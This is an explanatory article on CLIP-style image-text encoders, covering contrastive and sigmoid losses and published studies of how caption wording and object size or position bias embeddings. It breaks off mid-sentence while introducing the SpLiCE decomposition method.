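# How caption wording and object size affect CLIP-style image-text encoders

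## How a contrastive encoder scores a caption against an image

A contrastive image-text encoder is a pair of neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its own caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart, so the closeness of two embeddings can serve as a score for how well a caption fits an image. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

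Image search ranks pictures by their score against a typed query. Zero-shot classification sorts pictures into categories without labelled examples, by scoring each picture against captions such as "a photo of a dog". Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) note in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* that the two encoders are also used separately. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use the text encoder to process the prompt, and many multimodal language models (language models that accept pictures) use the image encoder. A flaw in either encoder can therefore affect systems that never compute a matching score.

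Reordering or rewording a caption without changing its meaning can shift its score against an image, and so can making an object in the image smaller. *CLIP Under the Microscope* (Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) documents both effects on ComCO, a set of rendered scenes with controlled object sizes. Following a photograph of a dog beside a cup and its caption, "a dog next to a cup", through the model shows where such shifts could arise.

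### From the photograph to one vector

Radford and colleagues trained two kinds of image encoder, and the vision transformer has since become the usual choice. It cuts a square image, typically 224 pixels on a side, into square patches. The number at the end of a model's name is the patch size in pixels. ViT-B/32, a base-sized vision transformer, uses 32-pixel patches, so it cuts the image into 7 × 7 = 49 patches. ViT-B/16 cuts it into 196, and the large ViT-L/14 cuts it into 256.

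Each patch becomes a vector of 768 numbers in the base models and 1,024 in the large one. The encoder adds a position embedding to each patch vector, a learned vector for that place in the grid, because the transformer otherwise has no information about where the patch came from. It also includes one extra vector, the class token (CLS), which does not come from any patch.

The vectors then pass through 12 layers (24 in the large model). The central operation in each layer is self-attention, which computes a new vector at every position as a weighted mixture of the vectors from all positions. The weights depend on the vectors' content and sum to one. The class token can therefore be affected by the patches showing the cup, as well as those showing the dog, the floor and the wall. After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the class token and projects it to 512 numbers (768 in the large model).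 This reduction from many vectors to one is called pooling. If the class token contains little information about the cup, later steps cannot recover what was lost.

SigLIP, a family of encoders from Google, uses an attention layer at the end of the network to combine the patch vectors into a single vector, a weighted mixture of them (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025, *SigLIP 2*). It doesn't need a class token to carry the information through the layers.

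### From the caption to one vector

On the text side, a tokenizer lower-cases the caption and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000 entries. It then adds start and end markers. The encoder converts each token to a vector and adds an embedding for its position in the sequence. "A dog next to a cup" and "a cup next to a dog" contain the same tokens in a different order, so the encoder receives different inputs for them and can produce different outputs.

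CLIP's text encoder has 12 layers. After the last layer, it keeps only the vector at the end-of-text marker and projects it into the same space as the image embedding.

Text encoders differ in which tokens each token's vector can draw on. With causal attention, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In the example, the vector for "cup" can contain information from "dog", but not the reverse. Only the end marker can draw on the whole caption, which is why CLIP pools there. With bidirectional attention, every token can draw on every other. Radford and colleagues chose causal attention to keep open the option of starting from a pretrained language model or adding language modelling as a second training task. Abbasi and colleagues describe most CLIP models as causal and name one bidirectional exception, a variant whose text encoder is the multilingual language model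 XLM-RoBERTa. They do not discuss SigLIP's text encoder separately.

The text encoder also limits caption length. Radford and colleagues give CLIP's limit as 76 tokens, but later papers generally count 77, which Lavoie and colleagues equate with three or four sentences. SigLIP's limit is 64 tokens. Ordinary captions are much shorter. Those in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, average 13.5 tokens, so truncation cannot explain a failure on a one-line caption.

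### The matching score and the loss behind it

Both embeddings now have the same number of entries. The model divides each by its length, so that only its direction remains, and multiplies them entry by entry and adds up. For an image $I$ with embedding $f(I)$ and a caption $c$ with embedding $g(c)$, the matching score is the cosine similarity

$$s(I,c)=\frac{f(I)\cdot g(c)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(c)\rVert}$$

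The score can range from −1 to 1. The outputs of the two encoders are combined only in this score, so the model never directly compares individual words in the caption with individual image patches.

Training works on batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. Write $x_i$ for the normalised embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ for that of its caption. The contrastive loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

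The first term is the loss for matching each image to its caption among all captions in the batch, and the second is the loss for matching each caption to its image. The factor $t$, the inverse of the temperature, sets how much a small difference in cosine similarity affects the loss. The model learns $t$ along with its other parameters. In CLIP it starts at about 14 (a temperature of 0.07) and is capped at 100.

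Here is a batch of three pairs, with invented scores:

| | "a dog on a sofa" | "a cat on a sofa" | "a red bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| photo of the cat | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| photo of the bicycle | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The correct pairs lie on the diagonal, and each has the highest score in its row and column. With $t$ at its starting value, the first row gives the dog caption a probability of 0.55, the cat caption 0.31 and the bicycle caption 0.13. The loss over all six multiple-choice problems is about 0.47, compared with 1.10 for guessing, so training can still lower it substantially. With $t$ at its ceiling of 100, the same scores give the dog caption a probability of 0.98, and the loss falls to about 0.006. At that value of $t$, a gap of 0.04 between two cosines gives odds of about 55 to 1.

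CLIP's batches hold 32,768 pairs, which gives roughly a billion pairings per step. Most are easy to tell apart, like the dog and the bicycle. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argue in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that such pairings do little to make the model learn word order. Web data rarely contains two captions that use the same words in different orders to describe different pictures, so an encoder can reach a low loss by detecting which things a caption mentions. By the same reasoning, the most conspicuous object is often enough to match a picture to its caption, if no other picture in the batch contains it. The loss also has no term that compares two wordings of one caption, so any agreement between paraphrases is a by-product of training.

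### SigLIP's yes-or-no loss

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the multiple-choice problems with a separate yes-or-no decision for every pairing:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other, and $b$ is a learned bias. (The formula printed in their paper has the sign of $b$ reversed, but their pseudocode matches the version above.) The batch of three requires nine decisions, and the correct answer is "yes" for three of them. A batch of 16,000 has 268 million mismatches and only 16,000 matches, so Zhai and colleagues start training at $t=10$ and $b=-10$, which strongly favours "no". The dog photo and its caption then get 10 × 0.30 − 10 = −7, which is a probability of about 0.001. Training has to raise the scores of true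 pairs and adjust $t$ and $b$ until matches are classified as "yes".

Adding the same amount to every score in the table leaves the contrastive loss unchanged, because that loss depends only on differences within a row or column. It changes all nine terms of the sigmoid loss, so absolute scores matter during training with that loss. They don't matter in ordinary use. *BiCLIP* (2026) explains that people typically classify images with SigLIP by running a softmax (the multiple-choice formula above) over the candidate captions, which cancels the bias. Zhai and colleagues adopted the sigmoid loss mainly for efficiency. It gave better models than the softmax loss at batch sizes below about 16,000, and the gap closed as batches grew.

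### The models and their training data

A handful of models come up again and again in work on caption wording and object size.

- OpenAI CLIP is the original, with 400 million pairs that Radford and colleagues collected from public internet sources and did not release.
- OpenCLIP is an open-source reimplementation. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, used it to train OpenAI's architectures on LAION. Other versions use DataComp.
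- The XLM-RoBERTa variant, "CLIP Roberta" in the tables of Abbasi and colleagues, has the bidirectional text encoder described above.
- SigLIP has the sigmoid loss. Its training data is WebLI, Google's collection of 10 billion web images with their alt-texts (the short descriptions that web pages attach to images).
- SigLIP 2 keeps SigLIP's architecture and adds further training tasks, among them writing captions and reconstructing the features of hidden patches.
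- NegCLIP is OpenAI's ViT-B/32 after Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned it on COCO with hard negatives, in this case captions with swapped words.

LAION and DataComp both come from the web. *LAION-5B* (2022) contains 5.85 billion image-text pairs, and its 2.32 billion English pairs are called LAION-2B. An existing CLIP model filtered these pairs, so LAION is not fully independent of the models that people compare using it. *DataComp* (2023) started with 12.8 billion candidate pairs, and the selection made from them is called DataComp-1B. COCO is smaller and cleaner, with around 100,000 training photographs. Each image has five human-written captions, which makes COCO a convenient source of test sentences. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025), for instance, uses 40,000 of its images.

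The first two models on the list share the ViT-L/14 architecture and most of their training recipe, but one was trained on OpenAI's data and the other on LAION-2B. Cherti and colleagues found that they reach nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test (75.5 percent for OpenAI's model and 75.2 percent for LAION's). When the task is to find the right COCO photograph for a caption, the LAION model ranks it in its top five 71.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for OpenAI's. The researchers suspect that the training data causes this gap, and they found that batch size, the main remaining difference, has only a small effect. If the two models also differ in how they react to word order or object size, the training data is the first explanation to check.

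### What robustness requires

Robustness to wording and size comes down to two requirements.

The first requirement is that captions with the same meaning should get nearly the same score for the same image. A natural way to judge the difference is to compare it with the gap between the correct caption and the best wrong one. In the batch above, the dog photo's own caption scores 0.04 higher than the cat caption, so a rewording that lowered its score by 0.05 would put the cat caption first. An encoder that gave every caption the same score would meet this requirement and be useless, so Lee pairs stability under paraphrase with a check that captions with a wrong object, colour or number score lower.

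Wording mattered in the original CLIP work too. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a {label}." in place of the bare label, and a further 3.5 by averaging the text embeddings of 80 templates, including "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small {label}". These gains are only weak evidence of fragility, since a full sentence also clears up ambiguities (a crane can be a bird or a machine). But a single phrasing evidently did not give the best available embedding.

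The second requirement is that an object should still count toward the score when its size changes, as long as it remains clearly visible. For an image of a dog and a cup, "a dog and a cup" should score higher than "a dog and a spoon" whether the cup fills a third of the frame or a twentieth. The score itself can vary with size, because "a photo of a cup" fits a close-up better than a wide shot of a room. Where "clearly visible" ends is a judgement call that depends partly on how one defines size.

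### Three senses of object size

An object's relative size is its area compared with the other objects in the image. Its size in patches is the number of square patches it covers after the encoder divides up the image. Image resolution is the total number of pixels the encoder receives. These three measures are easy to confuse because a larger object usually covers more patches, and any object covers more patches at a higher resolution if the patch size stays fixed.

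Suppose the cup takes up a sixteenth of the picture:

| Encoder and input size | Patches in total | Patches on the cup |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 at 224 pixels | 49 | about 3 |
| ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels | 196 | about 12 |
| ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels | 256 | 16 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 576 | 36 |
| SigLIP B/16 at 512 pixels | 1,024 | 64 |

The cup goes from 3 patches to 64, but its size relative to the dog and its share of the patches stay the same. If pooling weighted all patches equally, the cup would contribute a sixteenth of the total in every row of the table, with finer detail in the lower rows. More resolution can thus help an encoder recognise a small object without giving that object any more weight in the embedding.

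Published retrieval scores do not separate the two effects. When Zhai and colleagues increased their base SigLIP model from 196 to 1,024 patches, with extra training at the higher resolution, it ranked the right photograph first for 50.4 percent of COCO captions, up from 47.2 percent. The gain is modest for five times the patches, and the average does not show whether small objects contributed to it. Separating the effects requires images in which only one object's size changes.

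## How object size changes the image embedding

Abbasi and colleagues built ComCO (Complex COCO Objects) to control object size in this way. They rendered its scenes in Blender, a 3D graphics program where they could set the number, position and dimensions of the objects. The dataset contains about 190,000 images, each showing two to five of 72 everyday objects, such as a dog, a cup or a fire hydrant, with a caption that lists them. They also built a companion set, SimCO, with about 85,000 images of 17 simple shapes, such as cubes, cones and stars, to check whether any effect of size also appears with plain geometric objects.

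In the size tests, one object in each image is larger than the others. Its position varies from image to image, so a bias toward one part of the picture should average out. Abbasi and colleagues chose not to make the images with a text-to-image generator because generators often don't give full control over several objects at once. Many generators also contain CLIP, whose biases could have shaped the test images.

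The tests compare a large object with the small objects beside it, rather than changing one object's size and keeping everything else the same. The dataset description also doesn't give the ratio between their sizes. The results can therefore show that size matters in these scenes, but not how quickly the effect grows as an object gets larger.

### Which object dominates the vector

The image-based object retrieval test checks whether an image embedding favors large or small objects. For example, the image encoder embeds a picture of a large dog with a small cup, fork and book, and then a set of pictures that each show a single object. The tester finds the single-object picture whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to that of the four-object picture. If it shows the dog, the test counts a match for the large object. If it shows the fork, the test counts a match for a small one.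 The test doesn't use the text encoder, so any preference has to come from the image side. Abbasi and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a three-object image that scores 0.824 against its nearest single-object image and between 0.527 and 0.705 against seven others.

The table gives the results for four-object ComCO images, in percent. The last column shows the large object's share from the paper's appendix, which differs from the main table.

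| Model | Large object | Small object 1 | Small object 2 | Small object 3 | Large object (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Roberta | 87.40 | 8.66 | 2.36 | 1.57 | 90.91 |
| CLIP LAION | 85.45 | 6.36 | 5.45 | 2.73 | 91.78 |
| CLIP DataComp | 85.16 | 5.65 | 4.95 | 4.24 | 93.30 |
| SigLIP | 77.66 | 10.11 | 6.38 | 5.85 | 94.03 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 65.22 | 17.39 | 8.70 | 8.70 | 67.86 (ViT-L/14), 85.00 (ViT-B/32) |
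| NegCLIP | 61.67 | 15.00 | 13.33 | 10.00 | 79.55 |

If size had no effect, each object would win about 25 percent of the time. The large object wins far more often than that in every model.

Abbasi and colleagues call these figures retrieval accuracy, but each row adds up to 100, so they are shares of the retrievals among the four objects in the picture. They exclude cases where the nearest picture shows something that isn't in the scene, so an encoder that often made such mistakes could still have 85 percent in the first column. The 85 percent also doesn't mean that the large object makes up 85 percent of the vector. Each retrieval counts only the closest match, so a slight advantage in every image would be enough for a share of 100 percent.

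The shares also seem to come from surprisingly few images. The tables give no counts, but OpenAI's percentages match 15, 4, 2 and 2 out of 23, LAION's match 94, 7, 6 and 3 out of 110, and SigLIP's fit a total of 188. The totals should be the same if Abbasi and colleagues counted every outcome on one set of images, so they probably left out the images whose nearest neighbour showed an absent object. If OpenAI's total is 23, its largest share, 15 out of 23, has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 45 to 81 percent. Even the low end is well above 25 percent, so the size preference looks secure, but the interval is too wide to rank the models.

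The appendix makes the ranking even less certain, because SigLIP has a weaker size preference than the LAION model in the main table but a stronger one in the appendix. The appendix figures match those in a preliminary paper on the same datasets, *Analyzing CLIP’s Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios* (2025), apart from a misplaced decimal point in the DataComp row (16.8 for 1.68). Rerunning the test could show which set is right. Abbasi and colleagues' project page links to the code, with a note that it is still under development.

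The large object is also favored in images with other numbers of objects. With two ComCO objects, where an even split would be 50 percent, the large one's share is 83 to 97 percent across all eight models in the appendix. With two SimCO shapes, it is 88 to 99 percent, so the preference isn't limited to everyday objects. The five-object ComCO rows are best ignored because they may be based on very few images. SigLIP's row, for example, has 80 percent for the large object, 20 percent for one small object and zero for the rest, a result that could come from just five images.

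A larger network doesn't remove the preference. One of the two largest image encoders tested, a ViT-H/14 trained on the filtered web collection DFN, has the highest shares for two, three and four ComCO objects.

The large object consistently accounts for a smaller share of retrievals with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 than with the LAION-trained model of the same architecture. In ComCO images with two, three and four objects, its share is 84, 74 and 68 percent with the OpenAI model and 95, 91 and 92 percent with the LAION-trained one. If the difference also appeared in photographs, training data would be the first explanation to consider.

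### What remains readable of the small objects

The embedding may still contain information about the cup even when retrieval fails, so a second test measures what a simple classifier can extract from it. Abbasi and colleagues computed embeddings of the multi-object images and trained a separate single-layer classifier for each place in the scene, one for the large object and one for each small object. Each classifier had to name its object from the embedding alone. The figures are each classifier's accuracy on images kept out of training, so they don't have to sum to 100.

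On four-object ComCO images, the classifiers identify the large object at least 99.9 percent of the time for all eight models. Their accuracy on the small objects is mostly between 15 and 24 percent, with a low of 12 percent for the DFN model and a high of 31 percent for NegCLIP. These percentages are all consistent with a single test set of 1,599 images, so chance affects them much less than it affects the results in the retrieval table. Random guessing among 72 equally common objects would be right 1.4 percent of the time, so the embeddings contain some information about the small objects, though much less than about the large one.

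These figures probably overstate the loss. The classifier for small object 2 has to distinguish it from small objects 1 and 3. If nothing in the image showed which was which, even an embedding that preserved all three perfectly would allow only one correct answer in three. In SimCO images with four shapes, nearly all the accuracies for small objects exceed that limit, so something in those images must help distinguish them. Two-object images avoid the problem because they contain only one small object, and they provide the study's clearest evidence that the embedding represents small objects more weakly. In ComCO, the classifiers identify the small object in 26 to 42 percent of these images and the large one in at least 99.6 percent.

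A single layer computes only a weighted sum of the image embedding's entries for each class, and a deeper network might recover more. But the restriction is fair for image-text matching, because the matching score is also a weighted sum of those entries, with the caption embedding's entries as the weights. If a classifier trained on labelled examples can't detect the cup this way, the caption "a cup" is unlikely to do much better.

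The results for images with two SimCO shapes depart from the pattern. The classifiers correctly identify even the large shape only 40 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model. These percentages are all multiples of 1/42, so the test set probably had only 42 images, and the training set may also have been too small.

### The weaker effect in photographs

An effect of size is easy to find in rendered scenes with one deliberately enlarged object. Abbasi and colleagues repeated the retrieval test on COCO photographs. COCO has no single-object pictures to serve as targets, so they first took some from another collection, DomainNet. With these targets, the largest of four objects accounted for between 36.6 percent (SigLIP) and 44.0 percent (NegCLIP) of retrievals. They then replaced the target pictures with the objects' names, embedded with CLIP's text encoder, and the largest object's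 share rose to between 44.7 and 51.5 percent.

Each row again sums to 100, so an even split would be 25 percent. In OpenAI's row with picture targets, the shares fall from 43.0 percent for the largest object to 28.8, 17.1 and 11.0 percent for the others. Every model shows a similar steady decline, which would make sense if the columns rank the objects by size. So the preference for the largest object exists in photographs too, but it is much weaker than in the renders.

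The version with names helps rule out another explanation of the ComCO results. A picture of a single dog probably shows the dog fairly large, so it might resemble the large dog in a four-object scene just because the two dogs appear at a similar scale. A name can't produce that kind of match because it doesn't show the object at any size, yet the largest object is still matched most often. Comparing a picture with a word is also closer to how people use CLIP.

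Several things could explain the gap between renders and photographs. The largest object in a photograph may be only slightly larger than the next, or it may be a table or bed that other objects partly cover. The study doesn't test these explanations. Photographs also differ from renders because people tend to photograph their subject large, in focus and near the centre, so part of what looks like a size preference in COCO may be a preference for the subject of the picture.

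The difference between OpenAI's and LAION's models on ComCO does not carry over to COCO. With picture targets on COCO, the largest object's share is 43.0 percent for OpenAI's model and 39.4 percent for LAION's, the reverse of the order on ComCO. With names as targets, the shares are 51.5 and 45.5 percent. The results therefore show no stable difference between the models for the training data to explain.

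### Crowded out or too small to recognise

A small cup can be missing from an image embedding because a larger dog outweighs it, or because the cup covers too few pixels for the encoder to recognise, even if the dog weren't there. ComCO can't separate these causes because its small objects both cover fewer pixels and appear beside a large object. Some tests by other groups help separate them by removing the large object.

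*VL-CheckList* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a model scored the correct caption for an annotated photograph above the same caption with one noun swapped for another. Guessing would be right half the time. The paper grouped results by the area of the object's bounding box: small is up to 1,024 pixels (32 by 32), medium is up to 9,216 (96 by 96), and large is anything above that.

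CLIP gave the correct caption the higher score for 88.77 percent of large objects, 81.82 percent of medium ones and 75.65 percent of small ones. Its error rate more than doubled from large to small objects, and its 13.12-point drop in accuracy was the largest among the seven models tested. CLIP was also the only one that keeps image and text apart until the final score, while the other six let words and parts of the image interact inside the network. But one of those six, TCL, lost 11.24 points, nearly as much as CLIP, so these results are weak evidence that CLIP's single image vector causes the drop.

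Object size affects CLIP's accuracy on attributes and relations as well as on object names. When Zhao and colleagues replaced an attribute such as a colour or material, CLIP's accuracy fell from 69.30 percent for large objects to 61.33 percent for small ones. When they replaced the relation between two objects, it fell from 71.07 to 60.74 percent. They conclude that size is less critical for relations than for objects. However, CLIP's 10-point loss on relations is substantial, because guessing gives 50 percent on this test and the loss removes about half of the model's advantage over chance.

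In a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, a 32 by 32 box shrinks to about 15 by 15 when CLIP scales the image's shorter side to 224 pixels. It then covers roughly a quarter of the area of one patch in a ViT-B/32. VL-CheckList therefore tests a more extreme condition than a small but easily visible cup. An accuracy of 76 percent on such objects is better than one might expect, and the rest of the scene may partly explain it, since a kitchen makes "fork" more plausible than "surfboard" even if the fork is too blurred to make out clearly. VL-CheckList also doesn't hold location constant, and CLIP's accuracy falls by a similar amount from the centre of the image to its margin.

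Cropping a photograph to one object and rescaling the crop removes most of the competing content, so the object takes up most of the encoder's input, whatever its original size. Liu, Hu and Nevatia (2023) did this for annotated COCO objects in *Efficient Feature Distillation for Zero-shot Annotation Object Detection*. They enlarged each bounding box by a factor of 1.2, cropped the photograph to it and classified the crop with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. The model was correct for 61.3 percent of the large objects, 62.2 percent of the medium ones and 36.9 percent of the small ones.

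The equal results for large and medium objects suggest that an object's size in the original photograph hardly matters once the object fills the frame, as long as the crop has enough detail. Small objects remain hard even without a large neighbour, so competition can't fully explain their poor results. Enlarging a 30-pixel crop to 224 pixels doesn't add the missing detail.

Missing detail is only part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned only CLIP's normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, on labelled crops from 48 of the 65 categories. Across all 65, accuracy rose by 32 points for small objects, to 68.8 percent, and by 23.5 points for large ones. Many of the small crops evidently contained enough information to identify the object, but the original model used it poorly. Liu and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training images, in which objects tend to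 be large, clear and central.

### One object at a time

The design that comes closest to changing only object size predates ComCO and comes from *SI-Score* (2021). Yung, Romijnders and colleagues cut 614 objects of 62 kinds out of photographs and pasted them onto uncluttered backgrounds. In the part of the dataset that varies size, the object stays upright in the centre and grows from 1 to 100 percent of the image area in steps of 1 percent. This part has 92,884 images, with the same object shown on the same background at many sizes.

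Yung and colleagues compared two small CLIP models with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Because the ResNet-50 is much more accurate on ImageNet, they also expressed each model's accuracy as a percentage of its own best result across all sizes. They cautiously report that, by this measure, the CLIP models may do slightly better on small objects and the ResNet-50 slightly better on medium-sized ones. These results don't suggest that CLIP has unusual trouble with a small object that stands alone. Each image contains only one object, so the results don't show whether a large neighbour would change that.

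Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) found a similar result in a much broader comparison, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*. They tested 84 CLIP models and 127 ImageNet classifiers without language training on ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation images for factors such as pose, colour and size. All the models were less accurate on images labelled "Smaller" than on the whole set. At the same overall accuracy, the CLIP models lost less accuracy on the "Smaller" images than the other models did, and they also did comparatively well on images labelled "Larger".

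Tu and colleagues suggest that models of every kind rely on typical object sizes because the training data rarely draws attention to unusual ones. If so, some of the difficulty with small objects is common to image classifiers and has little to do with how CLIP matches images to text. However, ImageNet has one official label per picture, and a model can identify the main object without representing the cup beside it. CLIP's good results on ImageNet-X are therefore compatible with its strong bias toward larger objects on ComCO.

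### What zooming in can recover

If models struggle to recognize small objects because they fill little of the frame, zooming in should help. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made 324 versions of each ImageNet picture by combining 36 scales, some zoomed in and some zoomed out, with nine positions. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classifies 75.03 percent of the pictures correctly from the standard crop. For 96.78 percent of all the pictures, it classifies at least one of the 324 versions correctly.

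The second figure is an upper bound, because choosing the right version requires knowing the answer. More attempts also mean more lucky guesses. Taesiri and colleagues calculate that a random guesser with 324 tries would score 32.4 percent. The result is more convincing with only the 36 most useful crops, where CLIP's upper bound is still 94.19 percent but the random guesser's score falls to 3.6 percent. So for most of the pictures that CLIP gets wrong, there is some framing that it would classify correctly. AlexNet, a network from 2012, shows the same effect, improving from 56.16 percent with one crop to 90.03 percent with the best of 324.

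It is hard to choose the right crop without knowing the correct label. Zooming in on the centre raised the accuracy of all the ImageNet-trained models in the study but not of CLIP. This held even on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two difficult test sets where the important object is usually central and the surroundings contain more distractions than in ImageNet. Taesiri and colleagues observe that CLIP does best at a scale that leaves enough background around the object, and that it performs poorly on a single object in a tight crop. They leave open whether the image encoder or the text encoder is responsible. It could plausibly be the text encoder, because web captions usually describe whole pictures, and a tight crop of a cup may look unlike anything that people caption as "a photo of a cup". Making an object larger in the frame can therefore remove useful context along with the distractions.

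## Why pooling loses small and off-centre objects, and how to recover them

Abbasi and colleagues attribute the size preference to pooling, the step that turns many patch vectors into one embedding. They argue that if every patch has some influence on the class token, the object that fills the most patches has the most total influence.

To test this, they took 8,000 ComCO images with one large object and two small ones, and summed the class token's attention over each object's patches. On average, the large object received more attention than the small ones. They also describe the bias as a general feature of vision transformers, but the image encoders in their appendix are all CLIP-style models, so the wider claim rests on reasoning about the architecture.

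### What patch counts alone predict

The experiment adds up the attention over all of an object's patches, so it doesn't show whether a patch on a large object gets more attention than a patch on a small one. Suppose a dog fills 60 of the 196 patches in a ViT-B/16 and a cup fills 10. If the class token spread its attention evenly over all the patches, the dog would get 30.6 percent and the cup 5.1 percent, a sixfold difference that comes only from the number of patches each one fills.

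Dividing each object's total attention by its number of patches would reveal any extra preference for large objects. If the dog got 42 percent and the cup 5 percent, each dog patch would get 0.7 percent and each cup patch 0.5 percent, so the dog would get more attention than its size explains. Abbasi and colleagues don't report attention per patch. Their result fits the patch-count explanation, but it would look much the same if there were also a preference for large objects.

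Proportional weighting could also produce the strong size preference in the retrieval test. If the embedding in the example is a weighted sum of four perpendicular directions, one each for the dog, the cup, the fork and the background, its cosine similarity is 0.46 with the dog's direction and 0.08 with the cup's. The dog's picture would then be the nearest match every time, even if the dog covered 12 patches and the cup 10. The large object's share of about 85 percent on ComCO therefore doesn't require extra attention to large objects. Small objects may sometimes be the nearest match because real objects have overlapping embeddings and an encoder recognises some objects more easily than others.

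Patch counts explain less of the classifier results. A classifier can still detect a cup that contributes 5 percent of the total if little else in the picture varies along the same direction, and the number of patches doesn't determine how much else does.

### The same object away from the centre

In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that an object's position matters as well as the number of patches it covers. A cup at the edge of a picture counts for less than the same cup in the middle.

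Their first test uses 418 photographs from What'sUp, a dataset built to test spatial relations. Each photograph shows an object on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table, chair or armchair. Instead of having the model identify the relation, as in the original task, Chew and colleagues ask it the easier question of what is in the image. The model chooses among four answers: the object alone, the furniture alone, both (the correct answer), and a wrong answer with as many tokens as the correct one. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

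The centred set consists of the 105 photographs with the object on the furniture, where its average distance from the image centre is 6 percent of the image diagonal. The other 313 photographs form the off-centre set, with average distances of 19 percent for objects under the furniture and 26 to 27 percent for objects beside it. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 17 models, ordered from the narrowest gap to the widest. EVA02 and ViTamin are newer CLIP-style encoders, and SuperCLIP adds a classification task to CLIP's training.

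| Model | Centred | Off-centre | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 76.7 | 17.5 |
| SigLIP at 512 pixels | 97.1 | 69.6 | 27.5 |
| NegCLIP | 50.4 | 22.6 | 27.8 |
| SuperCLIP ViT-B/16 | 50.5 | 22.4 | 28.1 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| ViTamin-L | 92.3 | 57.8 | 34.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 41.6 |
| SuperCLIP ViT-L/16 | 60.9 | 11.8 | 49.1 |
| EVA02 ViT-L/14 | 88.6 | 35.1 | 53.5 |
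| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7 | 10.5 | 55.2 |
| EVA02 ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 89.5 | 33.5 | 56.0 |

Every model does much worse on the off-centre photographs. Several score below 25 percent, which suggests they are systematically choosing a wrong answer rather than guessing. In Chew and colleagues' example, CLIP's answer changes from "a pot and a chair" to "a chair" when the pot leaves the centre. The second answer is true but incomplete, as one would expect if the embedding had lost the pot.

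Neither a larger network nor a higher resolution reliably narrows the gap. The larger OpenAI and OpenCLIP models have smaller gaps than their base versions, but the larger SuperCLIP has a wider one. Higher resolution doesn't help EVA02. The OpenAI and OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 models share an architecture, but their gaps differ by 24 points, which again points to the training data as a possible cause.

Standard preprocessing could have produced a false centre bias, because it crops photographs to a square and can cut off objects near the edges. Chew and colleagues checked every What'sUp image after cropping and found the objects still visible. They also repeated the comparison without the objects under furniture, which might be partly hidden or in shadow, and the gaps changed little. But people photograph a pot on a chair more often than a pot beside one, so part of the difference may come from how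 common each arrangement is in photographs.

Their second test, GRID, places one small picture on a textured background with no other objects. The background is divided into a grid, typically 7 × 7, and each picture appears once in the central cell and once in a random cell of the outer ring, at the same size. The pictures come from three standard classification datasets, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Food-101, with 100 pictures from each of ten classes per dataset. This makes 6,000 images for each object size. The object's side is one, three or five times the patch size.

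At the smallest object size, the gap in accuracy between centred and off-centre objects is far narrower than on What'sUp. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classifies 30.5 percent of centred objects correctly and 26.0 percent of off-centre ones, while OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 classifies 35.2 and 31.4 percent. Accuracy drops by 3.4 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 2.1 points for OpenCLIP's. Low accuracy on centred objects limits how large these drops can be. If the choice is among ten classes, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scores only 9 points above chance on centred objects, and it loses more than a third of that margin on off-centre ones. Chew and colleagues also plot results at larger sizes for the two OpenCLIP models, where accuracy rises but the gap remains.

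GRID shows that position matters when object size is fixed, but it doesn't explain why the gaps in What'sUp reach 56 points. The most obvious difference between the datasets is that What'sUp photographs have a large piece of furniture in the middle of the frame, while GRID images have only texture around the object. Pooling may lose little information about an off-centre object on its own and much more when a central object competes with it, but neither dataset tests this directly.

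### Where the information disappears

An off-centre object could be missing from the embedding because the patches never represented it well, or because pooling discarded it. To find out which, Chew and colleagues used two kinds of analysis on encoders with a class token.

The first analysis breaks an image embedding down into words. A method called SpLiCE starts with the text embeddings of a long list of concept words, the columns of a matrix $C$, and looks for weights $w$, none of them negative, whose weighted sum of columns comes close to the image embedding $x$:

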